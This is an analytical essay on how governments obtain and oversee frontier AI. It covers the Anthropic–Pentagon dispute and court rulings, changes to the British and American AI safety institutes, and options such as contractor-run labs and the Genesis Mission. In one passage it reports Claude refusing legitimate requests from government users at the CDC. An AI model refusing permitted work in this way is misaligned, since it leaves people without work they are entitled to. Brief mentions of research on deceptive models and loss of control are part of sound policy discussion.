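The best public record of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies started using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work with a looser usage policy than the commercial one. The policy permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision.

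These limits didn't trouble the Pentagon at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

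Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two exceptions. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where mistakes kill people. On surveillance, he argued mainly that lawmakers hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible. For example, American agencies can buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant. A person would need weeks to turn such records into a detailed account of one life, but a model could do it for millions of people.

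When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to compel companies to supply goods for national defence. These threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Anthropic is both too dangerous to buy from and too important to do without.

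Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

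### What OpenAI agreed to

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It published some of the contract's wording and negotiated additions a few days later, after public criticism. The contract permits use for all lawful purposes but also lists limits.

| | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI accepted |
|---|---|---|
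| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, in line with existing law |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Means of enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, OpenAI's own safety filters and cleared OpenAI staff |

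The limits on weapons differ most. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every strike. The Pentagon writes this policy itself. OpenAI says its contract refers to the policy as it stood at signing, so loosening the policy later wouldn't loosen the contract. That protection is useful if a court would enforce it, but a dispute might never reach one because the relevant facts would be classified.

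The added wording brought OpenAI fairly close to Anthropic's position on surveillance. The word "intentional" could still allow agencies to collect Americans' data while looking for something else. OpenAI also said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer. But OpenAI runs its models from its own cloud and can apply its own filters, whereas Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude Gov, and couldn't alter or shut down the model once the military had it. So although OpenAI made a weaker promise, it is better able to notice if the Pentagon breaks it.

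### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on 9 March, one before Lin in San Francisco and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the first designation | Agencies could use Claude again, but didn't have to |
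| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation | The Pentagon could continue to exclude Anthropic |
| 27 August | Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims | A permanent block on the first designation and the wider bans |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one | The exclusion from Pentagon contracts stood |
| 13 October | Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider | The case continued |
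| 18 November | The government opposed the request | The court had still to decide |

In early September, between the two main rulings, Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). Lin's ruling didn't cover the second designation, so he wasn't necessarily defying her.

The request for reconsideration asks either the same three judges or all the court's active judges to rehear the case, which courts rarely agree to do. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because the full court has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government argues the case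 raises no legal question of broad enough importance to justify a rehearing.

### Where the pressure came from

The Pentagon's own spending gave it very little power over Anthropic. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. In February 2026 Anthropic's run rate, the yearly revenue implied by its current sales, was $14 billion, so the agreement accounted for at most

$0.1 billion / $14 billion ≈ 0.7%

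By the third quarter Anthropic was earning $100 million roughly every 13 hours.

Hegseth's order threatened far more of Anthropic's revenue, because it would have forced defence contractors to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly value of the agreement and about 14% of the February run rate. More than 100 business customers contacted the company to ask what the designation meant for them. One partner switched to a rival's model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration.

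A company deciding whether to refuse can estimate its expected loss as

L = R + pS

where R is the revenue from the contract, S is the other business that the government threatens, and p is the chance that the threat succeeds. With R = $0.1 billion, S = $2 billion and p = 50%, the expected loss is $1.1 billion, and more than 90% of it comes from the threat. If the company expects a court to block the threat and lowers p to 10%, the loss falls to $0.3 billion. Independent courts can therefore do more to protect a contractor's safety limits than a long list of customers can. Lin blocked the measures 27 days after Hegseth announced them, before most of the damage had occurred.

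Anthropic could also afford to wait. It raised about $81 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, with the second designation still in force, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A start-up that lost a seventh of its expected revenue might not have survived long enough to win in August. Anthropic's resistance is therefore poor evidence that smaller contractors could resist too.

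The Pentagon was vulnerable too, because it had relied on one company for AI on its classified systems. Hegseth's order allowed six months to replace Claude. American forces used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks failed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. Michael said in May that the Pentagon would "never again" depend on one model, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

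That is good advice for a buyer, and it matches the earlier argument for keeping a second supplier. But each additional supplier makes it easier for the buyer to drop one that insists on a safety limit. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If all but one developer will allow a use the government wants, that developer's refusal protects its conscience and reputation but doesn't prevent the use. A limit that matters to the public therefore has to apply to all suppliers, which means it has to be in law.

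### Who should decide what is allowed?

The Pentagon has a serious argument for setting the rules itself. Voters choose a president, Congress decides what the armed forces may do, and courts can strike down illegal orders, but nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If every supplier could add its own rules, the military would have to follow the moral views of dozens of companies, and those views could change whenever a company replaced its chief executive. People who approve of Anthropic's two limits might object if another supplier refused to let its software help defend an ally that the supplier disliked.

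The America First Policy Institute, which supports the Trump administration, made this case to the D.C. Circuit. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier can endanger an operation by withholding or restricting a technology, even without intending sabotage.

The Pentagon's most worrying example is a suggestion that, according to Michael's court testimony, Anthropic's leaders made during negotiations in December 2025. They said officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer. This arrangement resembles Hart and colleagues' example of a privately owned nuclear arsenal.

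The government's lawyers also argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*). If they are right, the buyer has to trust the developer. But the same argument applies to every closed model the Pentagon might buy instead, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in itself than its competitors.

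Anthropic replied that it had never tried to make military decisions. It hadn't objected to particular operations, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. An unnamed Anthropic executive had apparently asked a software vendor about Claude's role in one operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company didn't object to that operation. In Anthropic's view, it was refusing to sell its product for two uses, as an engine maker might refuse to certify a car engine for aircraft.

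The comparison works well for autonomous weapons, since the developer knows more than the buyer about how its model fails. It works less well for surveillance, because Claude might be very good at it and Anthropic's main objection was political. The company thinks a democracy shouldn't do some of the things the law permits. Elected legislators are better placed than a company to decide what surveillance to allow, but Congress hadn't voted to approve AI surveillance of this kind. "Lawful" included whatever Congress hadn't yet forbidden, and the executive branch would usually be the first to interpret the law, often in secret.

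The Pentagon's argument justifies refusing to sign a contract with limits it dislikes. The Pentagon could then have bought another model. But the argument doesn't justify punishing Anthropic in its dealings with everyone else, because an elected government can make its own military decisions without Anthropic losing its other customers.

The two sides also still disagree about what Anthropic refused. According to Freedom Bunker, Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the company didn't allow its software to be used for battlefield management or weapons development. Lin's account of the negotiations mentions only the two prohibitions. Michael may have been thinking of defence contractors that use the commercial version, which has stricter rules.

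### What the courts did and didn't decide

The rulings concern what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, beyond declining to buy from it. Neither court decided whether Anthropic's limits are wise, and neither required the Pentagon to buy Claude. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Much of her evidence came from the government's own statements, including Hegseth's accusation of "arrogance" and Michael's four-page justification, which cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond first. The law behind the first designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no evidence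 that Anthropic would.

The law behind the second designation is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the majority required no hostile intent under this law and asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did require malice.

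The majority relied partly on occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests, including one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the fuller account in Lin's order, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The incident shows that safety training can get in the way of legitimate public work, but it is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for different users.

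The rulings are compatible on the two laws, because a company can meet the broader definition of a risk without meeting the narrower one. They conflict on free speech. Lin concluded that Anthropic's public criticism had provoked the measures. The appeals court's majority concluded that Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, not its views on AI policy, had provoked the exclusion. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority left it to the president and the defence secretary to balance "the competing risks".

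If the September ruling stands, it will weaken every contractor's ability to insist on limits. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, which is critical of the ruling, asks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether a logistics company that wouldn't send staff into a war zone without protection would also become a supply-chain risk. Anthropic complains in its rehearing petition that the majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

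On that reading, OpenAI could be more vulnerable to exclusion than Anthropic was. It controls the cloud its models run on and the filters that determine what they will answer, whereas Anthropic had no control over Claude Gov after delivery. That control makes OpenAI's limits easier to enforce, but it could also give a future defence secretary grounds for excluding the company.

But the ruling has a narrower effect than Hegseth's original order. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the wider measures. A defence contractor may have to remove Claude from its work for the Pentagon, but Hegseth can't stop it from using Claude to serve an airline.

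### What ministers did to their own institutes

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Three days earlier the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the AI future, and both countries had declined to sign the summit's declaration. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious security risks, such as the use of AI to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

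Kyle also said that the institute's work wouldn't change, which was nearly true, since bias had been a minor part of it. In one early test, the institute found that a model suggested different careers to a teenager depending on how wealthy the parents were. The institute continued to study dangerous capabilities, safeguards, models that deceive their testers, and AI's effects on society, including political persuasion. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control. Adam Beaumont, who came from GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott, the institute's first director, but Ian Hogarth stayed as chair.

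American priorities changed more. In January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI safety, and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left the following month. In March the institute's parent agency reportedly sent its research partners a revised agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety" or "AI fairness" and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

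| | AISI (Britain) | CAISI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Tests of biological, chemical and cyber risks; research on safeguards and loss of control | Voluntary tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Dropped or reduced | Bias | Fairness and "responsible AI" |
| Added | Criminal misuse; closer work with security agencies | Checks on foreign models; opposition to foreign rules that burden American companies |

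The last American addition, protecting American companies from foreign regulation, matters most because CAISI is also supposed to find faults in those companies' models. This is a mild version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict. A tester who reported that an American model was dangerous would give foreign regulators a reason to restrict it.

The new priorities also affected the tests. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models included a measure of how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions, which is worth knowing about models that people use for news. But the administration had specifically asked for such tests of Chinese models in its AI plan, and it didn't ask for the same scrutiny of how American models treat American politics, beyond a general demand that they be free of ideological bias.

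By the test proposed at the start, AISI suffered a small displacement and CAISI a larger one. AISI kept its funding and continued to publish, whereas CAISI stopped publishing its evaluations. Ministers did not point to new evidence in either case that bias had become less of a problem.

The democratic argument that favours the Pentagon applies here too. Ministers are entitled to change the priorities of a public body, and many voters would rather AISI studied bioweapons than biased career advice. But these priorities changed quickly, and in both countries a cabinet member could announce the change without a vote in the legislature. This weakens the argument that a public laboratory's safety priorities would be more dependable than a company's.

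### Who can say no?

A company can refuse an instruction and keep its staff, its model and most of its income. It can also publish its reasons and sue. A civil servant who disagrees with an instruction can usually only object, then comply or leave. If they leave, the tests and any models stay with the government, and the minister can give them to someone more willing.

In Britain, an AISI researcher who thinks an instruction conflicts with the Civil Service Code can complain to a manager, then to a nominated officer, and finally to the independent Civil Service Commission. The Code covers honesty and objectivity, so it would help a researcher if a minister told them to falsify a result, but not if the minister told them to stop studying a risk, because choosing subjects is the minister's job. If the complaint fails and the researcher still can't carry out the instruction, the Code says they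 must resign.

British law also protects employees who reveal dangers to health or safety, but not if they commit a crime by doing so. Much of what AISI's staff know is secret, and the Official Secrets Act has no public interest defence. A researcher who believed ministers were hiding a dangerous result would risk prison by telling a newspaper.

American officials also have limited rights to speak. The government may restrict its employees' speech in ways that would be unconstitutional for the general public, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Courts weigh the employee's interest in speaking against the government's need to run its services. In 2006 the Supreme Court went further and held that the First Amendment doesn't protect what employees say as part of their official duties, which would include a CAISI tester's report that a model is unsafe.

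The Whistleblower Protection Act gives CAISI's staff more protection. It covers those who reveal a breach of the law, an abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Federal employees may also refuse an order that would require them to break the law. But disagreeing about which risks deserve study normally isn't protected, and staff in their one-year trial period have few ways to challenge a dismissal. In February 2026 the administration also finalised a rule that makes it easier to dismiss career officials whose posts influence policy.

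Contractors' protection is limited too. The law gives them some protection from punishment but doesn't entitle them to the government's business. When the government merely ends or refuses a contract, courts apply the same balancing test to them. Lin held that the test didn't fit Anthropic's case, because the government had gone far beyond what a dissatisfied customer could do, but that Anthropic would have won under it anyway. If the Pentagon had quietly let the $200 million agreement lapse, Anthropic would have had a much weaker case.

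Whoever controls a company holds its power to refuse, and they may not care about safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public good against profit. Its new shareholders may still ask why it is giving up billions of dollars, and its next chief executive may agree with them. If the company then stopped refusing, employees who objected would have little more power than civil servants, although they could more easily move to a competitor.

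The same discretion also allows a company to be more cautious than its government customers would like, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In a state laboratory, a minister could overrule such a decision.

Britain has a procedure for disagreements about spending that would also be useful for disagreements about AI safety. The most senior official in a department must object if a minister's spending plan is improper, unworkable or poor value. The minister can then go ahead only by giving a written direction, which the government normally publishes and the auditors see. Ministers have used such directions many times, so they still make the decision, but they must take formal responsibility for it. No equivalent procedure covers AISI's safety findings, so a minister who overrules its scientists doesn't have to tell Parliament.

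## Which mixed arrangements are available, and which job suits which?

The government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory is America's best-established way to mix public and private work. Sixteen of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories work this way. The department is now using them to combine its supercomputers and scientific data with companies' frontier models.

### Inside a contractor-operated laboratory

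At Los Alamos, the government owns the site and a contractor employs the scientists. The contractor changed in 2006 and 2018, and each time most of the staff stayed on under the new employer. A government that put an AI team in such a laboratory could therefore replace bad managers while keeping most of its engineers.

The government pays the contractor's costs plus a fee that depends partly on a yearly performance grade. It also covers most claims for damage, unless the contractor's managers acted in bad faith. In 2014 a drum of waste burst in an underground store in New Mexico because Los Alamos had packed it wrongly, and the store closed for almost three years. The government cut the Los Alamos contractor's fee for that year by about 90%, to roughly $6 million, and later put the contract out to tender. The recovery cost hundreds of millions of dollars, most of it public money. A contractor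 that let someone steal a frontier model's weights would presumably lose its fee and perhaps its contract, while the public bore the rest of the damage.

The department sets the budget and the main programmes and approves the choice of director. The contractor decides whom to hire and how to do the work. Because the government reimburses its costs, the contractor keeps little of what it saves by cutting corners, which reduces the main danger in Hart and colleagues' model. Reimbursement also gives it little reason to economise, as with the contractors on NASA's Moon rocket.

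This arrangement avoids federal salary scales, but it does much less to protect safety priorities. A contractor that objects to an order can give up the contract, but the next contractor will take over the machines, the weights and most of the staff.

### The Genesis Mission

The US government's Genesis Mission trains specialised scientific models but relies on companies for frontier ones. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The order that created it, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares it to the Manhattan Project and makes the energy secretary responsible for carrying it out. Darío Gil, an under secretary at the Department of Energy, runs it.

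| Part of the mission | What the state owns | What it had by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandums with 24 organisations | Nothing | A basis for later agreements |
| Private models that laboratories tune | The computers and data, and sometimes the tuned weights | OpenAI models running at Los Alamos |
| Partner commitments | The right to use credits and models for a time | Pledges worth $2.5 billion |
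| Project awards | A licence to use inventions, and rights in delivered data | 297 projects, mostly small |
| Genesis-Science-1 | The same access to the weights as anyone else | Apparently no model yet |

The memorandums commit the two sides to very little. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia among the signatories. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes its memorandum as a framework for sharing information and a path to later agreements. Ten weeks after Anthropic signed, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products.

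The laboratories' work with private models is more substantial. According to the Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet *Genesis Mission Models Team*, the laboratories tune frontier models for their own use, build agents on top of American companies' models, and train smaller scientific models on their own simulations and experiments. OpenAI has also installed reasoning models on Venado, a state-owned supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from the nuclear weapons laboratories share, but running the models there doesn't make them public property.

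Tuning a model complicates its ownership. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), a set of draft contracts for teams that win Genesis funding, offers two main options for a tuned model. Either the party that did the tuning owns the new weights, or the laboratory and its partner own them jointly. In both cases the original model's licence still applies, so a laboratory could own a tuned model but not be allowed to use it for some purposes.

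Under the more open of the two sets of data terms, the government may use, copy and publish any data that a team delivers, which presumably includes weights. It gets no right to weights that stay on the team's computers, so the list of deliverables matters as much as the ownership clause. Teams usually keep their patents, but the government gets a free licence to use the inventions. It can also make the owner license them to others if the owner doesn't put them to use or if public health or safety requires it.

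By July 2026, companies and other partners had pledged more than $800 million in computing, cloud credits, model access, expertise and some cash, according to the Department of Energy (2026). FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that the total had reached $2.5 billion by November. These pledges may cost the companies much less than that. Anthropic spends about 15 cents per dollar of revenue on serving customers, so if the whole $2.5 billion were tokens at list prices and other companies had similar costs, supplying them would cost about $375 million. The laboratories would still benefit, but after using the credits they would keep only their results and some experience.

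Genesis-Science-1 is the part of the mission closest to a public model, although a company is building it. Arcee AI (2026), a small American developer of open-weight models, says it will find the computing power, prepare the data, and train and release the model. Laboratory scientists will supply research materials, set realistic tasks and judge the results. For example, they might give the model an old Fortran program and conflicting records from a half-finished simulation, then check whether it chooses a sensible next step.

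This division of labour suits both sides, because Arcee has trained a model with 400 billion weights and the laboratories can recognise good science. Once Arcee publishes the weights, a laboratory can keep using the same version for years, and nobody can withdraw it. But most of the experience of training it will belong to Arcee's engineers, and the department will need them, or others with similar experience, for the next version.

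The mission has delivered some useful tools. In July the department showed a video of a platform that gives researchers several companies' models through a single sign-on, without a separate purchase for each one, though some of the audience had hoped for a live demonstration (FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*). In October it released free instructions, written by laboratory staff, that help AI coding tools with scientific work (ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research*, 2026). The department had also chosen its first 297 projects (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026), most of which are too new to have produced much science.

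Funding may limit what comes next. Both houses of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis spending at about $468 million, less than 5% of the estimated yearly cost of a state frontier laboratory. Gil denies reports that his office is diverting money from other research to the mission, according to Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

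### Public evaluators inside private companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host outside evaluators, and a government could send its own. A government evaluator working inside a developer could watch a training run, examine models that the company uses only internally, and ask engineers why they dismissed a warning. Testers who receive only a finished model can do little of this.

Nuclear power provides a precedent. America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, where they can go almost anywhere without notice. It normally moves them after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the operator. Bank supervision shows why such a limit is sensible. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

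Unless the law guaranteed access, an AI evaluator would have less power than a nuclear inspector. The company could end the visit, choose which meetings the evaluator attends, or use a confidentiality agreement to block a report. A foreign evaluator would also need the American government to tolerate the visit, which AISI can't take for granted. A government should therefore insist that its evaluators can report to their own agency without the company's approval, and rotate them every year or two.

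Four people at each of the five leading developers would cost about £3.3 million a year at AISI's top rate of pay, which is only 5% of its budget.

### Several suppliers and a public fallback

A second supplier protects a government against one company's refusal, price rise or bankruptcy, but much less against events that affect both. If each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, and the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. Adding a 2% chance of an event that removes every supplier at once, such as an export ban, raises this to about 2.2%, and a third supplier reduces it only to 2.0%. This is a good reason to follow Lu and colleagues, who advise governments to diversify their chips, experts and energy supplies as well as their software vendors.

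An open-weight model on public computers protects better against the shared risks, because nobody can withdraw it. Renting 2,000 H100 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $35 million. They could run roughly 1,000 copies of a model with 70 billion weights, each serving many people at once. In normal times, researchers could use most of the chips.

A fallback may fail because officials have never used it or because software written around a company's model does not work with the replacement. An agency should move some real work to the fallback for a day every few months to find such problems early. The government also becomes responsible for the fallback's safeguards, which a commercial supplier would otherwise maintain. If companies stopped releasing good open-weight models, the fallback would fall further behind the frontier each year.

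### Why shares or a seizure wouldn't give a state the capacity to build

Senator Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company. The R Street Institute cites reports that senior Trump administration officials have held early talks with OpenAI, Anthropic and others about buying shares or collecting part of their profits. Either plan could give the public some of the money AI earns.

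A government that buys shares in a company gets only the rights attached to them. In August 2025 the American government agreed to buy about 10% of Intel, the chipmaker, without a board seat or any special right to information. It has much more say over US Steel through a single "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. A government that wants to inspect models or block a dangerous release can seek those powers in a law or a contract without buying half the company. At the $900 billion valuation that The Star mentioned in May, half of Anthropic would cost $450 billion, which would pay for 45 years of running the state laboratory costed earlier.

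Even full ownership doesn't guarantee that the engineers will stay. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier developer, imagines a government that gradually takes over an unwilling one. First the government demands an existing model, which soon falls behind. Then it forces the company to remove the model's refusals. Staff stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves, and a few important researchers leave. They can join a rival at once because California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements. Investors and customers notice the slowdown, which leaves the company with less money and user data for training its next model.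 The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

This thought experiment assumes that staff resent the takeover, but in a war or after a disaster, many might stay willingly. Its first step is harder to dispute, because a seized model stops improving unless somebody keeps training it. If open-weight models stay as close to the frontier as they are now, anyone could download an equally good one after about seven months.

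### Choosing for two governments

A middle-sized state might have a million public employees, good universities and one public supercomputer, but no frontier developer. Such a state needs different arrangements from the United States for most of the four jobs, partly because it can't give orders to the developers.

| Job | Government | Arrangement | Deciding criterion | What should reopen the choice |
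|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Middle-sized state | Small civil-service unit that shares work with allies | Accountability | Developers or their government refuse it early access |
| Testing | United States | Civil-service unit with evaluators inside companies | Accountability | A developer shuts an evaluator out |
| Safety research | Middle-sized state | Grants to universities | Talent | Open-weight models fall more than a year behind |
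| Safety research | United States | Contractor-operated laboratories and university grants | Talent | The department moves the safety money elsewhere |
| Adapting models | Middle-sized state | Public team using open-weight models, only where commercial ones do badly | Cost | A commercial model does as well for less |
| Adapting models | United States | National laboratories tuning private and open-weight models | Talent | A supplier forbids an important use, or a better American open-weight model appears |
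| Training a frontier model | Middle-sized state | None: two suppliers and a public fallback | Cost | Both suppliers withdraw, or allies offer to share the cost |
| Training a frontier model | United States | None: several suppliers and a public fallback | Speed | Only one good supplier remains, or all refuse a use that Congress has approved |

**Testing.** Both governments should employ their own testers, because an official has to take responsibility for the verdict. Thirty testers at AISI's top pay rate would cost the middle-sized state about $7 million a year, and thorough tests of 20 models could cost another $10 million in tokens. That state should leave some of the tests to its allies and focus on what they are unlikely to check, such as how models behave in its own language and public services. AISI's free software would save it some time.

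The United States can also use its national laboratories for tests that involve nuclear or biological secrets. Los Alamos has already worked with OpenAI to measure how safely scientists can use AI in a laboratory. In both countries, a minister who wants the testers to study something else should have to publish an order.

**Safety research.** Universities can offer researchers the freedom to publish, and a minister can't easily redirect a grant a university has already received. Grants therefore suit a state that couldn't pay AISI's salaries, although the researchers would have to rely mainly on open-weight models. America's contractor-operated laboratories can pay more than the civil service and have supercomputers and staff with security clearances. But they answer to a department that wants the Genesis Mission to succeed, a conflict of interest like the Atomic Energy Commission's. Their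 safety work should have its own budget, and some of that money should go to universities that don't depend on the department.

**Adapting models.** Buying is faster, so a middle-sized state should start there and build only what it can't buy, as Singapore did for Khmer and Lao. Rearranging the earlier break-even formula gives the commercial price at which its own model stops being worthwhile:

p* = c + F / q

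Suppose the adapted model has a fixed cost of $10 million a year, costs $0.50 per million tokens to run, and processes 5 trillion tokens a year. Then p* is $2.50 per million tokens. If a company offers an equally good model for less, the state should buy it and move its team to another language or task.

A state that mainly fears being cut off from foreign AI can also contract companies from its own region. In November 2025 France and Germany announced a partnership with the European companies Mistral AI and SAP to provide AI for public administration. Lu and colleagues report that the system will run in European data centres under a board of European nationals. This reduces dependence on America, but it could leave both governments dependent on Mistral.

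The American laboratories should adapt the models themselves, mainly because the people who understand the data already work there and much of that data is secret. They should keep their training data and tests in a form that works with any model, so that they don't have to start again if they lose a supplier.

**Training a frontier model.** The middle-sized state would break even on building its own model only if it would otherwise spend $14.3 billion a year on buying AI. That is $14,300 for each public employee, far more than it is likely to spend soon. Ten such states could share a $10 billion laboratory for $1 billion each, but they would have to agree on where to put it, whose laws apply and who can switch it off. Reaching that agreement might take longer than building the laboratory.

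The United States could afford a frontier laboratory by itself. It would cost about as much each year as the ten national laboratories of the Department of Energy's Office of Science, which have a combined budget of $9.8 billion and 28,445 staff, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* (2026). But it would probably spend its first few years catching up with private labs, and it would concentrate power in the executive branch. Buying from several companies avoids most of these problems, provided that Congress sets the same limits for all of them.

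If one of the American triggers occurred, a contractor-operated laboratory would be better than a civil-service unit, because it could pay more and use existing secure sites. It should begin by further training the best open-weight model available, which would give the government a usable model within months while the team learned to train its own.

Officials who chose an arrangement may be slow to admit that a trigger has occurred, so the national auditor could check the triggers once a year. The responsible minister could then explain to the legislature why the government was keeping or changing the arrangement.
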